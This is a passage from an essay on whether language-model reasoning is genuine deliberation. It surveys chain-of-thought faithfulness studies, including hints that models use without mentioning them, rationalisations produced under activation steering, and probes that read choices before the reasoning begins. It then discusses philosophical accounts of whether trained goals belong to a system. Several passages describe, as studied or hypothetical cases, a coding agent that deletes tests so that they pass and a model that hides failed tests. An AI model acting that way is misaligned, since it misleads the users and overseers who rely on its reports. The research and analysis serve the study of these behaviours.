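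The last column describes when the agent chose, so it can be true together with either of the other two. For example, an agent's goal may lead it to choose the cheaper flat as soon as it has read the listings, and the agent may then write out reasons that don't affect the choice.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts systems that think and then act with systems that decide and then explain. If a system writes its decision first, the decision can depend only on the prompt and what the system observes, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. If the system writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can influence the decision, but the order doesn't prove that it did, because the model may have settled on a decision before it wrote anything.

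### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers began testing this before reasoning models existed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a rationalisation for it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put errors into them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

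In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning models mention the hints they use. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that the user seems to favour, a visual pattern or a clue in the metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. For example, if a model answers B without a hint but C when a hint points to C, its reasoning should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their rates as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

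Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the classification method.

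Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. Hints influenced the answer in those 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted answers. That is a lot for a hint such as a visual pattern, which has no bearing on the question. A user's opinion is different because it may be some evidence about the right answer, so a model that follows it is not necessarily following a surface cue.

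A low acknowledgement rate means that the written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer, but the reasoning may still have affected it too. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for C, and that argument may then have led it to answer C.

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. Something other than the rivers' lengths must have determined at least one of the answers. Reasoning models did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

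### Choices that a probe can read in advance

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) suggests that when a model uses a hint without acknowledging it, it may have settled on the hinted answer while reading the prompt and then written a justification. If so, a probe should be able to detect the choice in the model's activations before the model writes any reasoning.

Four studies trained probes of this kind. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether a model would refuse a request. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave models questions with two possible answers. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had a model follow a group conversation and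 decide whether to speak. Such studies need access to a network's activations, so they use open models, most of them small.

They report AUROC, which for tool calls is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Study | Choice | AUROC before the reasoning |
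|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Call a tool or not | Above 0.90 in all four tests |
| Ri and colleagues | Refuse or comply | 0.84 to 0.95 |
| Cox and colleagues | Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Cox and colleagues | Does a conclusion follow logically? | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Mendi and Bent | Speak or stay silent | 0.66 |

The results depend heavily on the task. In Cox and colleagues' study, answers were hardest to read in advance on the logic questions, where reasoning helped most. One model, Gemma 2 9B, got 65.4% of these right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. On the anachronism questions, reasoning raised its score by less than half a percentage point. We would expect this if models work out an answer in writing only when they need to, and otherwise write reasoning for an answer they have already reached.

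These scores also need the usual comparison with predictions made from the input alone. A probe trained on refusals might only detect how dangerous a request sounds. A classifier that Mendi and Bent trained on only the text of the conversation scored 0.63, almost as high as their probe. Ri and colleagues' text control used only the first word the model generated, so it can't rule out that their probe was detecting features of the input.

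Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the choice. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average for the other cases. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, much as Bush and colleagues had written plans into the Sokoban network. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the task and the direction. Adding the corresponding difference for an unrelated decision reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues similarly saw a steered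 model support a wrong answer about sport by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

These rationalisations make it hard to trust a chain of thought as an explanation. But they don't show that the choice came before the reasoning, because both groups kept steering the model while it wrote. The steering may have changed the reasoning, which may then have changed the choice. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-4B reversed 49% of its tool calls when it reasoned first and 18% when it didn't. The reasoning may have caused some of the extra reversals, or it may just have given the steering more tokens to act on. A cleaner test would change the activations only before the reasoning begins.

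### Whether later reasoning can reverse the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues compared their probe's readings from before the model began reasoning and from the end of its reasoning. The two readings agreed more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its mind while it reasoned, or the first reading may have been wrong.

Ri and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by cutting it short. They sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt, kept the first fifth of each, and had the model produce eight final responses from that point. If q is the share of those responses that are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how undecided the outcome still is. It is 1 when refusals and compliances are equally common and 0 when all the responses agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model. A score of 0.19 would mean that 5% of the responses differed from the rest.

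The text often read as if the outcome were still undecided. A chain of thought might lean towards refusing, then towards helping, but about 74% of these swings came at points where at least 95% of the responses that followed had the same outcome. Switching reasoning on or off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Since the cut came after the first fifth of the reasoning, that part may still have affected the outcome.

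Mendi and Bent found a larger role for reasoning. Qwen3-8B spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it did not reason first, compared with 23% if it did. An experiment that only deleted the reasoning would have overestimated the effect of its content, because a model can also depend on having some text in that place, whatever the text says. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with all of it. The content therefore had its own effect, which Mendi and Bent describe as modest but statistically reliable.

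Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning in two ways. Substituting an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting an argument for the wrong answer had a greater effect, and on anachronisms it changed more than half of every model's answers, even though a probe could predict those answers almost perfectly in advance. A model can therefore have a detectable leaning towards one answer and still give another when the reasoning supports it. Reasoning that agrees with the leaning will seem to have no effect when it is removed, even if different reasoning would have changed the answer.

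Probes can also follow a choice while a model reasons, but they may detect the option it is about to mention instead of the one it will choose. Just before an agent writes "ferry", its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that word, even if it is about to reject the ferry. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the option a model was about to mention and for its final answer. They tested both just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option in a logic puzzle. The probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to guessing. When they swapped in activations from just before the model named another option, it named that option instead in 70% of cases, but the final answer hardly ever changed.

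The pattern reversed when a larger model, Qwen3-8B, answered exam questions. The final answer was then the easier of the two to read, even before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't say which of these caused the reversal. Their result is a reason to check what a probe is reading in the middle of a chain of thought. It is less of a problem for probes that read a choice before the reasoning starts, because the model is not about to name an option at that point.

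In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of exam questions. On the easier set, which mostly tests recall, R1's answer often seemed to be set from the start. In 215 of 522 chains of thought, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, although the model might go through all the options several times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose as the text progressed.

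Later reasoning did sometimes reverse a choice. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1's reasoning initially favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and after it had gone through the options, the probe predicted that answer with 90% confidence. At the 38th step, the text brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer. This comes closer to a change of mind for a good reason than anything in the refusal experiments, but it is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

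### A goal in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested what a model does when its goal moves. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze, with up to 15 squares on each side, and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but swapping the start with the goal, or rotating or mirroring the maze, did not significantly change its performance. The model changed its route to suit the goal's new position, as a system controlled by that goal should.

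In some mazes the model needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The goal in the prompt controlled most of what the model did, but the key also influenced it.

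The researchers then tested whether some of the model's mistakes were reasonable given its internal representation of the maze. They trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it reasoned. The probe identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one, so the model may still have been pursuing the goal when it made them, but with an inaccurate map.

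This evidence is only suggestive. About 87% of the model's moves fitted the real maze, more than fitted the reconstructed one, so some of the differences between the two maps probably come from the probe rather than the model. The model also has only four directions to choose from, and two are often equally good, so a mistaken move will sometimes fit the reconstructed map by chance.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. But it got all of the first five moves right more often before the reasoning, 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map also became harder to read after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole route to the next step.

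To test whether the model used the map that probes had found in its activations, researchers patched in activations from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the words of the map in the prompt or just before the model gave its move. Patching single layers at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing everything the model has computed about the prompt's map is close to giving it a different map, so the experiments show that the goal in the prompt affects the model's moves, but not that the particular map and plan the probes found guide them.

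### What follows from a false report

A system can compare options without reporting that it did, so the often incomplete reasons that models gave in the hint experiments do not show that they fail to deliberate. The Sokoban players, for example, reject routes that don't work without writing anything. Language models can also report more in their chains of thought than in their answers. In Young's study, a keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their answers to the user. Keywords are a crude measure, but anyone who read only the answers would have badly underestimated how often the models acknowledged the hint.

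People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. This doesn't show that people never deliberate, for example when they choose a flat. Likewise, a model's failure to mention a hint on one question is not evidence that it never deliberates.

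However, the comparison only removes an objection. We have other grounds for thinking that people deliberate, and we would need separate grounds for thinking that a machine does. With the stockings, a surface cue clearly settled the choice and people then invented reasons for it, so the example doesn't help to show that a model chose for good reasons. The shoppers also explained themselves after choosing, whereas a chain of thought comes before the act and can change it, which makes it more like thinking aloud.

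A choice made early can still be a reasoned one. Ri and colleagues found that the signs of a coming refusal were weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, when the model had read nearly the whole request. They grant that some requests are clear enough to need no further thought, just as a woman with £1,000 a month does not need to deliberate about a flat that costs £10,000. A compatibilist who cares about responsiveness to reasons will ask whether the model would have complied if the request had been harmless. She won't mind whether it wrote anything first. Someone who thinks freedom requires deliberation will also need evidence that the network compared its options before the written reasoning began.

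Keshet denies that written reasoning is deliberation, even when it affects the answer. In his view, a reasoning model picks among alternatives by how likely or consistent they are, or by a score that someone else defined, and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. His example is a model that produces several solutions and chooses the most frequent one. He is right about that procedure, since counting answers doesn't involve weighing reasons. His description fits R1's answer about Python less well, because the model mentioned a relevant fact and changed its answer in the direction the fact supports. Keshet could reply that the fact meant nothing to the model. Editing its chain of thought would not refute him, because his objection holds even if the text has exactly the effects that a good reason should have.

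## Whether goals acquired in training can be a system's own

Suppose an experiment proved that a coding agent deleted a test because its goal was to get the tests to pass. Someone could still object that the goal wasn't the agent's own, since a developer had trained it in. Some philosophers think learning is what makes a goal belong to a system. Others think a goal that somebody else put there can't be the system's own, however the system operates now.

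### How a state gets its job

The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, but at first this state has no special influence on its behaviour. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and because the red pellets taste good, a connection forms between the visual state and pecking, so that the state now makes the bird peck.

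Dretske's theory says that an output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and three conditions hold:

1. States of type R go together with some feature E of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R goes together with E.

The third condition explains how the state comes to represent something. The connection formed because the state indicated red pellets, so indicating them is now its function, much as the heart's is to pump blood. If a red bead triggers the state, the bird has made a mistake, whether or not anyone is watching. If Dretske is right, learning can give an internal state a meaning that does not depend on a reader, which is a possible answer to Keshet's comparison of machines with thermometers.

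A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but a designer wired it that way. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, inherited its response. Dretske counted neither as an agent because neither had learned its response. Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer set up the connection between state and response. Butlin suggests that learning makes a system less dependent on what its designers knew, but he admits that more needs to be said.

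### Learning what an output leads to

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern in its activations correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the answer "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin says it has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

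He thinks reinforcement learning supplies what is missing, because it takes account of what an output leads to. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action, the program computes an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and moves the old estimate some way towards correcting it. R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

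Suppose the delivery robot must buy a ticket before it can board the ferry. Buying the ticket earns nothing, and boarding earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first trip, the error is 0 for buying the ticket and 10 for boarding, so the estimate for boarding rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for buying the ticket is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The robot has begun to value buying the ticket because it leads to boarding.

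On Butlin's view, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some outputs selectively, through a process that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and that promotes some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions. AlexNet fails this test because its answers don't affect which picture it receives next.

On Butlin's account, a trained system whose weights no longer change is still an agent, because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning. A delivery robot that learned its forward model from its own trips can be an agent, but an identical robot cannot if an engineer typed in the same figures, although McCarthy would say that both have options. Butlin also excludes programs that only solve bandit problems, in which they learn which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation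 they face next. By the same reasoning, the projective simulation program that learned to block an attacker would not count as an agent, although Räz was willing to call its moves rudimentary actions.

An engineer could record everything a reinforcement-trained robot does and use supervised learning to train another network to behave identically. Butlin calls only the original an agent, which is the hardest consequence of his view to accept. His reason is that the original buys tickets because its own past tickets led to deliveries. The imitator buys them because it was trained to copy the recordings, so the usefulness of tickets explains its behaviour only through the original's history.

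Butlin's account gives a reasonably clear sense in which a learned goal can belong to a system, because the standard by which the system's actions succeed or fail comes from its own learning and not just from a user's purposes. Enactivists would look for that standard in a body's need to keep itself alive. But the engineer chose the reward, just as evolution gave the bird its taste for pellets. Butlin also describes only a minimal kind of agency, and says that having a goal in his sense is different from having one in mind.

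### Language models after reinforcement learning

Butlin denies that a model trained only to predict text is an agent, because its outputs during training never affect its later inputs. Such a model extends its own text when people use it, but it has not learned to choose one word for the sake of what it can write next. He mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI adjusted by reinforcement learning to give answers people rated highly, but doesn't say whether it is an agent. Applying his account to this model or to later ones requires deciding what counts as an output.

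If a whole answer counts as one output, training on single questions looks like a bandit problem, because the model answers, receives a score, and then gets a new question that doesn't depend on its answer. On this reading, the model would not be an agent. But if each token counts as an output, every output changes the next input, and the score arrives only at the end. DeepSeek's training of R1 then resembles Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin counts this method as sufficient for agency, even though the system doesn't have to represent what its actions will lead to.

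The second reading seems better, because the model runs again for every token and an early token can change everything that follows. The case is clearer when developers reward an agent for completing tasks with tools, since a search or a failed test changes what the agent reads next. If deleting tests earned reward in training, passing tests is the agent's goal in Butlin's sense, whatever the user wanted. Much of what the agent writes may still depend more on its earlier training on text. Butlin allows for this, since he thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning from reward explains more of its outputs.

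The problem of imitation also arises with real systems, since DeepSeek released smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers, without reinforcement learning of their own. On Butlin's account, these models are not agents, even where they reason just as R1 does. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt that training history matters so much.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The opposite worry is that training makes a system somebody else's instrument. Its best-known form is an argument about people by Derk Pereboom, from *Living without Free Will* (2001). In each of its cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He has no irresistible desire, his desire to kill fits his second-order desires, and he would have acted differently in some situations with different reasons. As Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, explains, Pereboom designed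 Plum to meet the leading compatibilist conditions for responsibility. The argument runs:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control his states by a radio-like technology, pushing buttons to make him reason selfishly just before the murder. He is not responsible.
2. In a second case, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly, but cannot control him directly. This makes no relevant difference, so he is not responsible.
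3. In a third, Plum's home and community trained him to be just as selfish when he was too young to prevent it. Again there is no relevant difference.
4. In a fourth, Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and his selfish reasons lead to the same murder. There is still no relevant difference.
5. The best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in the first three cases is that a deterministic process beginning outside his control produced his action. The same is true in the fourth.
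6. So nobody is responsible for an action that comes about in this way, and compatibilism is false.

Matheson thinks the fifth step is unnecessary, because if the cases really don't differ in any relevant way, the conclusion already follows.

An obvious reply is that other people manipulate Plum in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Pereboom answers with another case, in which a machine that formed by chance produces the same states in Plum. If Plum still isn't responsible, manipulation by other people can't be what excuses him. The philosopher Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction. He starts with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case, says it isn't clear that this man lacks responsibility, and concludes that it isn't clear in the first case either.

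Pereboom's argument can be applied to learning machines by replacing his neuroscientists with a developer. In the first case, she steers a coding agent's activations while it works, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did in their experiments, and the agent deletes a test. In the second, she trains the agent to follow a specification that puts passing tests above everything else, then releases it and never interferes again. If the steering means that the deletion wasn't the agent's own act, Pereboom would ask why a deletion that results from training should be any different.

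One answer is that steering interferes with an existing way of weighing reasons, whereas training creates one. Fischer, who draws this distinction, denies that Plum is responsible in the first case, because the process that produces the murder isn't Plum's own, but thinks that he can be responsible in the second. This is plausible, but a critic could still ask why a process should belong to Plum just because nothing preceded it.

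### Diana's zygote

Mele's zygote argument removes any interference with an existing person. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into someone who will bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The resulting man, Ernie, is mentally healthy and self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, decides that a certain act is best, and does what Diana planned. As Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, reports it, Mele's argument has three steps:

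1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. There is no significant difference, for freedom and responsibility, between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele himself takes no side on the first step.

Diana needs a goddess's knowledge, but a developer with enough computing power could do something similar. She could train a thousand models from different random starting weights, give each the same simulated job, and release one that deletes the test. If the real job matches the simulation exactly and the program runs deterministically, the model will delete the test again. The developer would have selected an agent for one act, and that agent might still weigh reasons well.

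In *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, Mickelson (2020) objects to the last step. The first two steps show at most that free agents and determinism never occur together, but the conclusion is that determinism is what takes freedom away. Mickelson suggests elsewhere that Ernie's problem may instead be that he did not create himself. In that case, removing determinism would not make him free, and a radium source would not make the selected model free either.

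### Design and blind causes

Fischer answers Mele by changing who makes the zygote. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have a son called Ernie who performs the same act thirty years later. Their wish not to have a child surely doesn't affect whether he is responsible. It also wouldn't matter if they had wanted a child, or even if they had intended his later act. In another version, a robot at a clinic implants the zygote because a random-number generator shows a 1. Fischer can't see why replacing the robot with Diana should change anything.

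He concludes that Mele has shown only that designed and ordinary people are alike. Someone who starts with Diana's case will doubt that ordinary people are responsible, while someone who starts with John and Mary's will think that Ernie can be responsible. Huoranszki similarly argues in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* that having no control over one's zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

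Some compatibilists think the designer does matter. In 2014 Robyn Repko Waller argued that Diana's effective intention sets Ernie apart from people who came about in the ordinary way. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for passing tests because she wants working software, and the agent learns to delete tests as well as make useful repairs. She intended only the repairs. If another person's intention is what reduces an agent's responsibility, then, strangely, the deletions would be more the agent's own than the repairs.

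In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a test of responsibility that doesn't rely on intention alone. On their account, an agent is responsible for an action only if the action's main causal source, the factor most strongly and reliably connected to it, lies in the agent. Diana would have made a different zygote if producing Ernie's act had required one, so her plan is more reliably connected to the act than his deliberation is. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it does exactly what she wants is in a similar position to Diana's, unlike one who trains it broadly and can't foresee how it will handle a new job. This test seems a better guide than the mere fact of design because it distinguishes tight control from the kind of general influence parents have.

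### Taking ownership

Frankfurt thought that the origin of a person's motives was irrelevant to responsibility. On his view, if Ernie identifies with the desires that move him, he is responsible for acting on them, whether Diana or nature supplied them. This implies that a model with the right kind of second-order volitions would be no less free because a company had trained it to have them.

Mele's example of two philosophers makes Frankfurt's view hard to accept. Ann works long hours because she values her work. Beth has other interests, but their dean gets scientists to secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. On Frankfurt's view, she is as responsible for her new life as Ann is for hers, but most people feel that the dean has wronged Beth and that the new values aren't hers.

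Fischer and Ravizza can explain this feeling, because they require an agent to have made the mechanism behind her actions her own by taking responsibility for it. This normally happens during childhood and has three parts. The child comes to see that her choices affect the world. She accepts that other people can fairly praise or blame her for some of what she does. And she holds these beliefs because of the evidence. A girl who is scolded for breaking a vase may learn all this without thinking about it in general terms. If a scientist implanted the same beliefs in her, they would not rest on evidence in the right way.

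Training on text alone is unlikely to satisfy this requirement, because the model gets no feedback on the results of its own outputs. An agent that learns by using tools has better evidence of what its actions lead to. An experimenter could show this agent its own record and another agent's, where one of the two broke a program, and test whether it accepts responsibility only when the mistake was its own. If developers had just rewarded it for writing "I take responsibility", it would probably apologise in both cases, which would be much closer to an implanted belief than to ownership.

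The part about praise and blame is harder. A girl has plenty of evidence that people hold her to account, but a well-informed AI system would find that they mostly blame its developer or user. It could learn that it causes things without having much reason to think itself a fair target of blame. Training alone could not fix this, because people would also have to start treating such systems as answerable, and have good grounds for doing so.

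Pereboom would still object. Matheson notes that Pereboom argues Plum can also meet historical conditions in the first case. If neuroscientists can produce an agent's reasoning, they can presumably also arrange for him to take responsibility for it.

The contrast between Ann and Beth also suggests that retraining differs from first training. Retraining a model to hide failed tests after it has long reported them honestly replaces an existing disposition, which is not the case if the model hid them from the start. But developers usually train models in several stages, and it is hard to say when a model first has values that later training could override.

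An agent whose first goals came from outside might still make a goal its own by revising itself later. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its answers according to a list of principles, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. The model helped to shape what it became, but people had written the principles and decided what to do with the results. A stronger example would be an agent that noticed its habit of deleting tests, judged this wrong because users rely on the tests, and stopped even though stopping earned it less reward. The idea that users matter could still come from outside, since people also learn from others most of the standards by which they change themselves. But if its weights stay fixed, the agent would need another lasting way to change its behaviour, such as a note it consults in later sessions.

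### Designed agents and responsibility

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2016 and 2019 that artificial agents cannot be responsible because somebody designed them. They compared such agents to manipulated people, who lack the kind of control over their actions that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen disagrees in *Designing responsible agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025), arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

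Gudmunsen reaches this conclusion by taking philosophers' replies to design cases such as Ernie's and applying them to machines. Each reply allows that a designed agent could be responsible, but some put much stricter limits on how a developer could build one. If Frankfurt is right, the developer only has to produce the right structure of motives. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the system also needs a history in which it takes responsibility. Deery and Nahmias would require the developer to give up enough control that her plans are no longer the main source of what the system does. A company that has promised its customers predictable software may not want to give up that much control.

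This is a good answer to anyone who thinks design alone settles the matter. It doesn't show that any existing system is responsible, since a system could have an acceptable origin and still fail to understand moral reasons. Sceptics such as Pereboom will reject the conclusion, but their objection applies to people as much as to machines.

### Training and upbringing

Plum's third case offers the closest parallel between machines and people. In it, a community rewards a boy for selfishness and punishes him for generosity until he reasons as his teachers want. A developer does much the same when she adjusts a model's weights according to a reward. Neither the boy nor the model chose the lessons. Anyone who says that a trained goal can never be a machine's own therefore has to explain how the values a woman learned from her parents can be hers.

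Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, which Farnsworth tried to answer, removes the need for a cruel community or a scheming goddess. It has five steps:

1. When a person acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is, including her desires and values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that matter.
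3. To be ultimately responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way, using some standards that she already had.
4. She must then be responsible for those standards too, so she must have chosen them by still earlier standards, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

The argument doesn't assume determinism. If a woman got some of her values by chance, she didn't choose those either. The argument also applies to the agent that stops deleting tests, because the judgement that led it to stop came from what it had learned earlier. A machine that rewrote all its goals would still have to start with some way of telling better goals from worse ones.

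Compatibilists usually reject the second step. The woman who signed the rental contract needs control over her signature to be responsible for it, but it is not obvious why she also needs control over everything that shaped her character, such as whatever made her careful with money. Strawson can reply that he means ultimate responsibility, the kind that would make it just to punish someone in hell forever. But many people think ordinary blame requires far less, and if they are right, his conclusion doesn't undermine most of it.

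Training and upbringing differ in how much control one party has over the other and how much room the other has to revise what it was taught. A developer can copy a model, run it thousands of times and change it until she gets the behaviour she wants. Parents have one attempt with each child, who argues back, makes friends they dislike and grows up to question what they taught. If parents could control a child as closely as a developer controls a model, we would have some reason to excuse what the child later did. The size of these differences can vary from one machine to the next. They don't affect Strawson's argument, which would apply equally to a child nobody had tried to influence.
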